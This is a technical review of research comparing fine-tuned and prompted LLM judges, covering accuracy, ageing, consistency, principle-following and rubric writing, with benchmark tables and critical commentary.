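Huang and colleagues argue that all these failures have one cause. They say that fine-tuning on one task with one template makes the model degenerate into a task-specific classifier, which maps familiar kinds of input to a small set of labels and has lost the general abilities of a language model.

To support this, they trained three judges on each of the four datasets. The first was an ordinary generative judge built on Vicuna-7B. The second used the same model with a new output layer that produced only a label or a score. The third was built on DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that can read text but isn't designed to write it. If judging drew on the abilities of a large language model, the DeBERTa judge should do much worse than the other two.

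| Trained judge | JudgeLM test (%) | PandaLM test (%) | Auto-J test (%) | Prometheus test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, generating text | 82.4 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 0.826 |
| Vicuna, label only | 82.2 | 70.9 | 46.8 | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa, label only | 81.3 | 72.3 | 31.7 | 0.835 |

DeBERTa was about as accurate as the generative judge on three of the four tests. The exception was Auto-J's test, where many of the texts are probably too long for DeBERTa's 512-token limit. On PandaLM's test, the two had similar accuracy, but DeBERTa's F1 was 51.8% and the generative judge's was 60.8%.

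The trained judges agreed with each other case by case, which is stronger evidence that they learned something in common than similar overall scores would be. Two models can reach the same score in different ways, and a small model may succeed simply because the tests are easy. On the Prometheus test, the scores of the generative judge and DeBERTa had a correlation of 0.954. Each had a correlation of about 0.83 with the labels, so if their errors had been unrelated, their correlation with each other would have been about 0.69 (0.83 × 0.83). Both had evidently learned something that the labels only partly reflect. GPT-4 hadn't learned it, since its scores had a correlation of only about 0.63 with those of each of the three trained judges. GPT-4 wrote the Prometheus responses to match assigned scores, so the trained judges may have picked up how it writes when it is aiming for a 2 or a 4.

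I accept the argument as a description of what a judge does on data like its training data, but it overstates how much fine-tuning harms a model's other abilities. The study can't show that fine-tuning destroyed an ability, because it never tests whether the base models had that ability before fine-tuning. PandaLM's base was the original LLaMA, which Meta hadn't trained to follow instructions, so it had little of that ability to lose. GPT-4's much larger size could also explain much of the gap. Auto-J's response to the safety prompt also shows that one of the four judges could still use a new instruction.

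Both sides of the comparison are also out of date. OpenAI has since replaced the November 2023 version of GPT-4, and today's prompted judges would presumably score higher on most of these tests. Trained judges have changed too. FARE, for example, was trained on millions of examples in several formats, which is roughly the remedy that follows from the classifier argument.

### Sending the uncertain half to GPT-4

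If a trained judge is reliable only on familiar cases, it would help to know which cases are familiar. In the preprint of their study, though not in the published version, Huang and colleagues describe a method for this called CascadedEval. It measures how spread out the judge's token probabilities are while it writes its verdict:

H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v),

where T is the number of tokens in the judgment and pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t. For a verdict of a single token, probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B give H = 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69. The method then subtracts the base model's H on the same text, to isolate the confidence that came from fine-tuning. The trained judge keeps the more confident half of the cases, and GPT-4 judges the rest.

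| System | SALAD-Bench (%) | Average of four tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM alone | 82.8 | 69.7 |
| JudgeLM with GPT-4 | 96.4 | 77.5 |
| Auto-J alone | 72.8 | 69.1 |
| Auto-J with GPT-4 | 93.9 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4 alone | 98.8 | 78.9 |

Sending GPT-4 a random half of the cases would have brought both averages to about 74%, so choosing by confidence added roughly three points. Subtracting the base model's H made less difference, and JudgeLM's accuracy on the confident half of SALAD-Bench was higher without this step, at 95.1% compared with 91.6% with it.

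Escalating only the cases where the judge is unsure is a sensible way to save money on questions with right answers, but confidence is a less useful signal on contested questions. If nearly all the training labels favoured disclosure, the judge would be very confident that response A wins the infidelity case, and CascadedEval would never escalate it. CascadedEval would escalate cases where the training labels conflicted, but not those where they were uniformly one-sided.

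### How trained judges age

Even on a fixed task, a judge's inputs change because the models it evaluates keep improving. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects accuracy in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They used DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems with known answers, and sampled 20 solutions to each problem from a range of open models. The older, weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the problems per attempt, and the newer, stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. Each pair of solutions to be judged contained one correct and one incorrect solution from the same model, so a judge couldn't identify the correct solution by recognising a model's style.

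They then trained judges from three base models on 70,000 pairs from either the older or the newer group. The training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO, or both, with GPT-4o as the teacher. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the correct solution in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Writing Acc for this accuracy, the three main measures are:

- Future-proofing = Acc(newer responses) − Acc(older responses), for a judge trained on older responses.
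- Refresh advantage = Acc(judge trained on newer responses) − Acc(judge trained on older responses), both tested on newer responses.
- Question generalisation = Acc(questions absent from training) − Acc(questions seen in training), with new responses in both cases.

| Base model | Training | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Question generalisation, judge trained on newer responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
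| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −5.9 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | −5.5 |
| Ministral-8B | Both | −3.5 | +7.6 | −6.4 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −2.4 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −9.4 |
| Mistral-24B | Both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −10.2 |

Every judge trained on older responses did worse on newer ones, with an average drop of 3.6 points, but the untrained base models also dropped by an average of 3.5 points. Singh and colleagues interpret the trained judges' drop as a failure to generalise, though most of it seems to come from the newer responses being harder for any judge.

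Training on older responses also gave most of the benefit of training on newer ones. The Llama judge trained on older responses with both methods scored 55.3% on newer responses, compared with 27.8% for its base model. Training on newer responses instead raised the score to 59.3%.

Retraining from scratch is expensive, so Singh and colleagues also tried training the older DPO judges further on newer responses. They recommend this as a compromise, but it raised accuracy on newer responses by only 3.3 points for the Llama judge and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, and did not raise it for Ministral. Retraining from scratch raised it by 4.3 to 7.0 points. For the two Mistral-family judges, the accuracy gap between older and newer responses narrowed mainly because the judges got worse on the older ones.

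The drop on unseen questions is better evidence of overfitting. The untrained models' scores differed by less than two points between the two sets of questions, so the sets were similar in difficulty. The most accurate judge, Mistral-24B with both kinds of training, lost 10.2 points on questions it hadn't seen. It had probably learned the answers to some of the training problems, which makes new solutions to those problems much easier to judge. A developer who tests a judge on new responses to questions from its training data will therefore overestimate its accuracy.

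All these questions have checkable answers, and the judge is prompted to ignore style and put correctness first. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on MMLU-Pro, which includes questions on law and philosophy, and found smaller drops, but those are multiple-choice questions with one right answer. These results don't show how a judge trained on older chatbots' moral advice would handle newer advice. The result on unseen questions does raise the worry that such a judge might memorise verdicts from its training data. Unlike a maths judge that remembers a correct answer, a judge that remembers which response won the infidelity case has memorised only which side its annotators took.

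### More consistent verdicts

There is also good evidence for fine-tuning. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges contradict themselves, which requires no reference labels. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and, for each question, had every judge compare all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. They measured inconsistency as the share of pairs where the judge's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. They also counted how many of the 30 verdicts would have to change to produce a coherent ranking, where A beats C if A beats B and B beats C.

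In the easy version of the test, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Judge | Inconsistency, easy | Inconsistency, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (base) | 0.530 | 0.687 |
| M-Prometheus-3B | 0.245 | 0.490 |
| JudgeLRM-3B | 0.515 | 0.757 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.221 | 0.573 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 0.125 | 0.440 |
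| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 0.126 | 0.388 |
| GPT-5-Chat, prompted | 0.143 | 0.436 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.072 | 0.250 |
| People | 0.145 | 0.332 |

On the easy set, M-Prometheus-3B, the multilingual relative of Prometheus 2, was less than half as inconsistent as its base model, and the number of verdicts that would have to change fell from 8.1 to 3.7. All six trained judges in the study improved on their base models on the easy set, and five did on the hard set. The exception was JudgeLRM-3B, a small judge trained by reinforcement learning. Because these comparisons hold the base model fixed, they isolate the effect of training better than anything in the study by Huang and colleagues.

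The gains don't extend to every judge on safety questions. The inconsistency of the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 rose from 0.226 to 0.337 on the easy safety questions, although it fell on the hard ones. The base model also matters at least as much as the training. Qwen3-4B, a small general model not specifically trained as a judge, matched the best trained judge on the easy set and beat all six trained judges on the hard set.

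A judge can be consistent without being accurate. One that always picked the longer answer would never contradict itself, but it would do badly on LLMBar. Feng and colleagues argue that consistency and accuracy go together in practice, because across 13 general models, inconsistency had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on a standard benchmark. But none of those models was a fine-tuned judge, and fine-tuning could make a model more consistent by teaching it a simple rule. The results of the two studies are therefore compatible, since a judge can become more consistent while the range of tasks it judges well shrinks.

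Consistency has some value even when people disagree about which verdict is right. A counselling service, for example, would reasonably want the same pair of responses to get the same verdict every time. Prompting can also make verdicts more consistent. When Feng and colleagues had a model write one rubric per question and use it for all 15 pairs, inconsistency fell by 16.1%. The human figures are a useful comparison for the models' failings, but different people judged the two orders, so those figures include ordinary disagreement as well as error.

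### Where trained and prompted judges rank now

Current comparisons of general judging ability rely mainly on two benchmarks. One is *JudgeBench*, whose labels reflect objective correctness. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on it when it came out. The 30-billion-parameter judge trained on human reasons has since scored within three points of prompted GPT-5, although the two scores come from different set-ups. FARE-20B is still about 20 points behind GPT-5.

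The other benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2026), uses new prompts collected from people instead of reusing those of older tests. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases on factuality, focus, maths, precise instructions, safety and ties. Except in the ties category, a judge has to find the one good response among four, so guessing scores 25%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page covers 188 systems and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

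Wizwand, a website that gathers scores from papers, gives some idea of how judges ranked in early 2026. In January, the trained judge CE-RM-4B led its *Reward Modeling on RewardBench 2 (test)* leaderboard with 76.3%, just ahead of prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash with 75.9%. CompassJudger1-32B, also a trained judge and eight times the size of CE-RM-4B, scored 56.5%. Trained judges can therefore rank among the best or the worst, and their size is a poor predictor of their rank.

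Wizwand's April list, *Preference Prediction on RewardBench 2*, is more informative about training because it compares judges built on the same base model. Qwen3-8B scored 69.7% without judge training and 67.6% after being trained as a reasoning reward model. Giving the trained model a rubric from a 32-billion-parameter model raised its score to 73.9%. With Tulu3-8B-SFT, an older and weaker base model, the same kind of training raised the score from about 35% to 45.6%, and adding the outside rubric raised it to 59.6%. Judge training seems to help most when the base model is poor at judging.

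These lists are good for ruling out weak judges, but small differences in score mean little. On RewardBench 2, some papers have the judge score each response alone, while *Beyond Rubrics* shows it all four together, drops the ties and sets aside 500 cases for developing its method. Both procedures produce what is reported as a RewardBench 2 score, but the results aren't comparable. Good verdicts on maths can also offset poor ones on safety in an overall average.

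Malik and colleagues report that scores on the benchmark correlate highly with how useful a reward model is for picking the best of several responses and for training, so it is worth consulting when choosing a general-purpose judge. For value-laden questions, the ties may be the most relevant part, because several answers are equally acceptable and a good judge shouldn't strongly prefer one of them. *Beyond Rubrics* leaves them out because they don't fit a procedure that requires a single best response, and the infidelity question doesn't fit it either.

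## Judging by rubrics and principles not seen in training

A general benchmark such as RewardBench 2 tests every judge against the same standard. People who deploy a judge usually have their own standard, written as a rubric or a shorter principle such as "prefer concise answers". The judge probably never saw that text in training. How well it applies the rubric or principle depends on three abilities, and a judge can have one without the others.

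*Applying a supplied rubric* means using a criterion that is new to the judge. In the earlier infidelity example, response A favours telling the friend and response B is more cautious. If a counselling service wants responses that consider how the user knows about the affair, the judge should prefer B, because B raises that question.

*Reversing a learned preference* is harder. Suppose the training labels favoured disclosure, but the service's rule is never to press a user to reveal a secret. The judge should pick B under that rule, but A under another client's rule that puts the friend's right to know first. A judge that ignores both rules gives the same verdict each time and scores 50%, because that verdict is correct under one of them.

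Writing a good rubric means working out the criteria, such as the strength of the evidence and the friend's health, from the user's question alone.

### Training on 150 written principles

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to follow whatever principle the user supplies. The judge takes a principle, a prompt and a list of responses. It reasons briefly, scores each response from 1 to 5 by how well that response follows the principle, and ranks them all in one pass.

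The researchers curated 200 principles by hand, in five categories: content, structure, tone, logic and style. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for a new benchmark, RABench. For each principle and prompt, they told several language models to write a response that followed the principle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored and ranked the responses, and an algorithm merged the four rankings around the longest sequence that most of them supported. This gave about 4,000 training examples, which nobody checked by hand. For RABench, two people checked every ranking, and the researchers kept the 1,002 that both accepted, equivalent to 31,806 pairs of responses.

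They trained the judge with GRPO and the reward

R = 0.85 · R_accuracy + 0.15 · R_format.

The accuracy part of the reward compares the judge's scores and ranking with the merged ones and penalizes large mistakes more than small ones. If the merged scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the top two responses lowers the reward more than swapping the bottom two.

| Judge | RABench, all pairs (%) | RABench, safety prompts (%) |
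|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B (scalar) | 63.0 | 67.6 |
| FsfairX (scalar) | 71.4 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-8B (RewardAnything's base) | 71.3 | 77.7 |
| RewardAnything, 8B | 81.9 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 72.8 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 80.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 82.5 | 83.8 |
| RewardAnything, principles removed from training and test | 67.4 | 75.6 |

The trained judge beat its base model by more than ten points and came within a point of GPT-4.1, a leading model at the time. This is good evidence that training can teach a small model to use a principle. But the judge in the bottom row ranked two-thirds of the pairs correctly without seeing a principle. Presumably the models that write better responses also follow instructions better, so general quality often predicts the right order. The principles therefore add about 14 points, much less than the gap between 81.9%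 and the 50% expected from guessing. On safety prompts, a scalar model came within two points of RewardAnything.

The test principles aren't very new either, because they come from the same hand-made pool as the training principles, and the same four models labelled both sets. Prometheus's equally good results on unseen rubrics had much the same weakness. Three of the four labelling models also appear in the table, which should favour them, though it doesn't seem to have helped Gemini much.

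None of the five categories is moral. The closest is tone, which includes balancing honesty with encouragement. The judge scores responses to safety prompts by the same kinds of principle. Yu and colleagues wrote one ethical principle, about refusing harmful requests gently without refusing harmless ones, but they used it to train another model, so RABench doesn't measure how accurately the judge applied it.

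### Turning human comments into principles

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, drew their principles from existing human comments in the HelpSteer3 data, where up to three annotators had commented on each response. They had DeepSeek-V3 list the principles behind each comment, quote the supporting words, and mark whether the response satisfied each principle (yes, no or partially). For example, an invented comment on response A, "Honest and kind, but it never asks how the user found out," might become "honesty: yes", "kindness: yes" and "checking of assumptions: no".

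They then dropped the "partially" answers and any principle whose quotation didn't match the comment. The strictest filter kept a principle only if every other annotator had raised a similar one. It helped cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging the annotators' versions. Three volunteers checked 126 of the results, and a majority of them agreed with the extracted principle and answer 88.9% of the time.

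Requiring consensus is a sensible way to remove careless or eccentric comments, but it can also remove one side of the argument on a contested question. If one annotator objects that response A ignores the couple's privacy and the other two don't mention privacy, the filter drops the objection from the training data. The filtered data still has 1,414 different principles, and the most common words in them are clarity, accuracy and relevance.

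The resulting judge reads a prompt, one response and one principle, and answers yes or no. Its score is

s = ln p("Yes") − ln p("No").

Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a score of 1.39, and swapping them gives −1.39. Scoring this way takes a single token and less than a tenth of a second. A second version reasons first and takes more than ten seconds.

Wang and colleagues also built a test, PrincipleBench, from 487 pairs of responses where all three annotators agreed that one response satisfied a principle and the other didn't. It covers seven principles, none of them moral: clarity, factual accuracy, relevance, avoiding repetition, using the right language, including essential information, and meeting the prompt's requirements.

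| Judge | PrincipleBench (%) |
|---|---|
| One-token judge trained on principles, 70B | 91.6 |
| Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses | 89.5 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward (scalar) | 89.7 |
| Reasoning judge trained on principles, 32B | 83.8 |
| RewardAnything, 8B | 73.5 |

The Bradley-Terry model can't take a principle as input, yet it got only about ten fewer PrincipleBench pairs right than the best judge. A clearer or more accurate response is usually better overall, so a judge can do well on this benchmark with one fixed standard of quality. Having the principle as input helped more when it described a narrow quality. On repetition, the one-token judge scored 100% and the Bradley-Terry model 89.7%, while on factual accuracy the Bradley-Terry model was slightly ahead. Clarity, accuracy and relevance are common in the training data, so PrincipleBench is a weak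 test of judging by new principles. The comparison also includes no prompted frontier model.

RewardAnything matched GPT-4.1 on RABench, its developers' own benchmark, but did much worse on another group's benchmark. There it scored only 61.7% on factual accuracy and 62.7% on relevance, both common principles. Part of the gap comes from how correct answers are counted, because a judge that compares responses, as RewardAnything does, has to be right in both orders, whereas order can't affect a judge that scores each response alone. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about RABench scores.

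### Overriding a preference

The best evidence on reversal concerns style and correctness. RM-Bench's hard pairs set a correct, concise answer against a wrong one that is more detailed or better formatted. Yu and colleagues judged these pairs under several principles, from "only length matters" to "only correctness matters". RewardAnything chose the correct answer 82.5% of the time when told to consider only correctness, and 81.6% when length could only break ties. It did notably worse when the principle gave length and correctness equal weight. The wording of the principle therefore changed verdicts on the same responses, which couldn't happen if the judge had a fixed preference. However, most judges learn to prefer correct answers anyway. The length-only principle is a harder test of whether a judge follows the principle it is given, because one that does should pick the wrong answer almost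 every time. Yu and colleagues don't discuss that result.

The RewardAnything paper includes one example in which a principle conflicts with ordinary ideas about harm. A user asks how to steal a PlayStation, and the principle favours gentle teasing. The judge gave the lowest score, 1, to a sober refusal and 5 to a joking reply that hints at a plan before discouraging it. A reply that jokes and then lists tools for the job scored 2, above the refusal, but the judge's final ranking reversed that order. This is only one case, but a client who wants such a judge to keep its default standards on harm should test whether it does before relying on it.

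Wang and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison because they trained a Bradley-Terry model and a one-token judge on the same prompts and responses. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the Bradley-Terry model scored 64.2% and the judge scored 80.5%. The judge still scored 79.6% with "accuracy of information" as the principle for every question. On easy pairs, where the correct answer also looks better, the judge scored 85.5%, below the Bradley-Terry model's 89.2%. This is what one would expect if training on principles had weakened a general preference for polished answers. With 8-billion-parameter models, the gain on hard pairs was smaller, from 56.6% to 63.7%.

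For RM-Bench's safety questions, the researchers used the principle "safety compliance" for prompts that deserve a refusal and "compliance with prompt instructions" for prompts that deserve an answer. The one-token judge scored 96.9% this way, compared with 92.2% under the accuracy principle. So the principle can help steer the judge towards refusing or answering, but the researchers already knew which was right when they chose it.

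Wang and colleagues tested the judge on JudgeBench's reasoning problems, which have right and wrong answers. It scored 74.5% with "ethical compliance", the only openly moral principle in these tests, and 69.4% with "accuracy of information". The gap may be chance, but it is hard to explain if the judge was simply following the principles it was given. A better score under a principle therefore doesn't prove that the judge interpreted it correctly.

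None of these experiments had a judge compare the same two responses under opposing moral rules. The closest is the SAFETY-J experiment, where the safety critic was much more accurate on rule-based exchanges when its prompt included the rule. The experiment didn't test whether reversing the rule would reverse the critic's verdict. Newer safety classifiers also take a whole policy in the prompt.

### When judges write the rubric

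A user who has no rubric can ask the judge to write one. In *RubricBench*, Zhang and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy. They selected 1,147 pairs of responses that are difficult to judge, often because the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. People wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses.

| Judge | No rubric (%) | Own rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) | Gain from human rubric over own |
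|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |

A stronger model doesn't reliably close the gap. GPT-5.1 gained slightly more from a human rubric than GPT-4o-mini did.

Extra computation didn't close the gap either. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics per question and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it sampled, and repeatedly revising its rubric raised its accuracy only from 58.0% to 58.2%. Yet it reached 75.4% with two of the human criteria and 85.3% with eight.

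The likely reason is that each new sample misses the same criteria. Depending on the method, the models' rubrics contained only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of their own criteria matched no human one. Some of the unmatched criteria may be good, since this measure treats the human rubric as complete, but others are harmful. For example, one user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years and gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards a response that asks for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so the judge rejects that response and accepts one that assumes 3%. For the infidelity question, the equivalent mistake would be a rubric that requires a firm recommendation and penalizes response B for expressing doubt about the evidence.

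On the roughly 80 safety pairs, prompted judges that wrote their own rubrics scored between 25% and 39%, while the trained judges RM-R1 and FARE scored 60.0% and 63.6% without any rubric. Training seems to have given RM-R1 and FARE better defaults about harm than the prompted models could write down. With human rubrics, though, the prompted judges scored between 89% and 95%. Zhang and colleagues didn't give the human rubrics to trained judges, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of judge uses a good rubric better.

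Even with human rubrics, the best judge on *RubricBench* got nearly 15% of the pairs wrong. Some judges prioritized the criteria differently from how the rubric's writers intended. In one case, both responses met every criterion, and the judge invented another to break the tie. On a moral question, that extra criterion would reflect the judge's own taste. Reviewers had also removed subjective criteria and kept those on which the annotators agreed. *RubricBench* therefore measures the benefit of an agreed standard, which a contested question may not have.

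### Training the rubric writer

If models write poor rubrics, developers can train a model to write better ones. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), one model learns to write a rubric from the prompt, and another learns to use that rubric to choose between two responses.

*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared three models trained to write rubrics, including the one from *OpenRubrics*, with a prompted general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-4.1-mini applied all the rubrics. Over nine test sets, the trained writers averaged 65.1% to 67.7%, and the prompted model averaged 71.1%. The trained writers did better on RM-Bench's chat pairs, but on its safety pairs they scored 67.9% to 76.7%, compared with 86.1% for the prompted model. These results show that specialised training doesn't guarantee good rubrics in new areas, but not that training made the writers worse, because the base models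 differ.

The same paper qualifies the finding that computation doesn't help. Yang and colleagues use it to test each proposed criterion. A model writes a response that meets the criterion, then edits it to break the criterion. It also writes the best response it can that breaks the criterion, then edits that one to meet it. The criterion is kept only if a language model prefers the response that meets it in both pairs. Up to ten rounds of this raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average to 79.2%. *RubricBench* sampled more rubrics without such a test. On the infidelity question, a model that favours disclosure would pass the criterion "tells the user to speak up", so the finished rubric would also favour disclosure.

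Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, trained a rubric writer to be useful to a different, weaker judge. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes the rubric, and a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which never changes, uses it to score a better and a worse response between 0 and 1. The writer's reward is

R = 0.7 · (s_better − s_worse) + 0.3 · R_format.

If the judge gives the responses 0.8 and 0.5 and the rubric is in the right format, the reward is 0.51. The method uses no human preference labels. Instead, it can, for instance, treat a response from later in the model's training as better than one from earlier.

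They then gave the rubrics to judges that had played no part in the training. Each cell below shows accuracy with the untrained writer's rubrics, then with the trained writer's:

| Judge applying the rubrics | RewardBench 2 (%) | Its safety category (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (used in training) | 26.2 → 46.0 | 25.0 → 43.5 | 36.6 → 44.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7 → 62.4 | 49.9 → 55.3 | 49.3 → 63.4 |
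| OLMo-3-7B | 40.5 → 43.9 | 48.7 → 48.0 | 37.9 → 40.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1 → 28.7 | 38.5 → 31.9 | 22.2 → 35.8 |

The trained rubrics helped Qwen3-8B, a larger Qwen model, a great deal and the other two judges unevenly. On safety, they did nothing for OLMo and made Mistral worse. Nearly half of Qwen3-8B's gain on RewardBench 2 came from the ties category, where its score rose from 20.3% to 82.2%. Mistral's score on ties fell, so Qwen's gain is weak evidence that the rubrics help judges with questions that have several acceptable answers. All three judges are also weak compared with a scalar Skywork model, which scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2.

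Li and colleagues also compared the rubrics with expert-written ones for health questions. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge ranked 58.4% of response pairs in the same order as the expert rubrics when it used the trained writer's rubrics, and 52.5% when it used GPT-4.1's. The improvement is small, given that guessing would score about 50%.

Training made the rubrics more concrete. For a question about the largest area of a rectangle, the trained rubric writer put 80% of the weight on a criterion that contains the answer, 144. For a user overwhelmed by dread, an early rubric gave clear, empathetic language a weight of 0.30, while the final one gave 0.60 to coping strategies and 0.10 to an empathetic, supportive tone. A small judge can check for a mention of grounding techniques more easily than it can recognise kindness, and training rewards criteria that separate the two responses. On the infidelity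 question, the same pressure could produce a rubric with most of its weight on "advises telling the friend soon". Any judge could apply that criterion reliably, but the rubric writer would already have decided which advice is right.

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the weights more directly. Its rubric writer for emotional-support conversations is rewarded when the rubric scores the response people preferred higher, and rewarded further when the order of the weights matches the kinds of support in that response. If people preferred a reply that mostly comforts, for example, comfort should carry the most weight. This seems better suited to value-laden questions than rewarding whatever a small judge can check, although the priorities it learns are still those of the people who supplied the preferences.

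### Data that makes the rubric matter

Training teaches a judge to use a principle only if ignoring it leads to wrong answers. Ignoring it rarely does in ordinary preference data, where each pair has one winner and a single fixed standard can fit most of the labels. In Wang and colleagues' data, the same response can be labeled "yes" for accuracy and "no" for clarity, so a judge that ignores the principle must get one of them wrong. In RewardAnything's data, ignoring the principle leads to wrong answers less consistently, because the responses were written to suit each principle and the generally better ones often win.

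The training method may matter as much as the data. When Yu and colleagues replaced GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same examples, RABench accuracy was 62.3%, nine points below the untrained base model. They suspect that the fine-tuned model memorised its examples. This is one experiment on one base model, which isn't enough to conclude that supervised fine-tuning can't teach a judge to follow principles.

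For moral questions, the equivalent data would label pairs like the honesty and privacy responses twice, with one response winning under a rule that favours disclosure and the other under a rule that protects secrets. Neither RewardAnything nor the *RLBFF* judges were trained on such data. Their results are fairly good evidence that suitable training can make a judge follow instructions about accuracy and style, even when these conflict with its preference for polished writing. It is unclear whether a judge trained this way would also set aside a moral preference when a client's rule requires it, so a cautious client would test the same pair under both rules before trusting it.

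## Tests on moral, cultural and other contested preferences

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether fine-tuned judges that give their verdicts in text handle moral disagreement better than prompted frontier models. Such a test could give both kinds of judge the same responses to questions that divide people, then compare their verdicts with those of people on each side. The closest studies test prompted general models or scalar reward models. They are still useful, partly because one of them measures noticing moral considerations separately from weighing them.

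### What judges agree on

Cao and colleagues collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources, including votes between chatbots, rated summaries, and human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They asked 21 models which response in each pair was better. In separate prompts, they asked which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, empathy, hedging and harmfulness. They asked each attribute question twice, swapping the order of the responses, and kept an answer only if the model chose the same response both times. The attribute questions took 182.7 million calls.

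The models range from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters and include versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama and Kimi. None is a dedicated fine-tuned judge or a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. The main results are therefore for general models with a judging prompt, although a later experiment in the paper fine-tunes four of them.

Judges that disagreed about the winner mostly agreed about the attributes. Excluding the two models with severe position bias, two judges that picked the same winner agreed on 91.9% of the attributes that both had answered consistently, compared with 85.9% for two judges that picked different winners. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two responses about home workouts, though they agreed on the trade-off between the responses. All 19 rated response B more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently rated response A more insightful.

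People show a similar pattern. Seven people rated 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. When their answers were compared two raters at a time, they agreed on the winner in 57.6% of cases and on the attributes in 92.8%. But the researchers had picked these pairs because the differences were easy to inspect, and they asked about only two or three attributes for each. The results show that people can agree on the attributes and still disagree on the winner, but not how often this happens.

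### Where the agreement is weaker

The average hides large differences between attributes. These figures cover all 21 judges and only the pairs where two judges picked different winners:

| Attribute | Agreement (%) | Share of cases where both judges answered consistently (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 92.5 | 44.4 |
| Moralising tendency | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| Harmfulness | 91.5 | 5.0 |
| Empathy | 87.5 | 4.5 |
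| Neutrality | 74.8 | 4.5 |
| Respectfulness | 72.2 | 10.4 |
| Strategy quality | 68.4 | 21.6 |
| Correctness of the final answer | 66.0 | 9.9 |
| Factual accuracy | 64.2 | 14.8 |

Two judges choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so 64% agreement on factual accuracy is low. When judges pick different winners, they often disagree about which response is right, and weighing the attributes better wouldn't fix that. Agreement averaged 76.8% on the quarter of attributes that best predicted the verdicts, compared with 87.1% on the quarter that predicted them least.

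The 91.5% figure for harmfulness covers only one case in twenty. In the other cases, at least one judge reported no clear difference in harm or changed its answer when the responses were swapped. Judges seem to agree about harm when one response is plainly worse, but the figure provides little evidence about borderline cases.

The headline comparison also favours the attributes, because the researchers checked each attribute answer by asking again in the other order but asked for the overall verdict only once. When they used only one answer per attribute, judges agreed on 76.5% of attribute answers and 76.7% of winners, so the difference disappeared. When they counted "no clear difference" as an answer and corrected for chance, judges agreed slightly less about attributes than about winners. The finding therefore holds only for clear differences between responses.

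The list of attributes also limits what the method can show about moral questions. Most of the 87 attributes describe writing, reasoning or tone. None covers whether a response keeps a promise, protects somebody's privacy or respects a friend's interest in knowing the truth. In the infidelity case, the method could record that response A is more direct and response B more cautious, but not that B protects the couple's privacy. It is still unknown whether judges detect the same moral considerations.

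### Estimating the weights

To measure the weighing, Cao and colleagues fitted a simple model to each judge's verdicts:

P(judge picks A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇).

Here dₖ is +1 if the judge found that A has more of attribute k, −1 if it found that B has more, and 0 if it gave no consistent answer. The weight wₖ measures how strongly attribute k predicts the judge's choice, b is any general leaning towards A, and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss.

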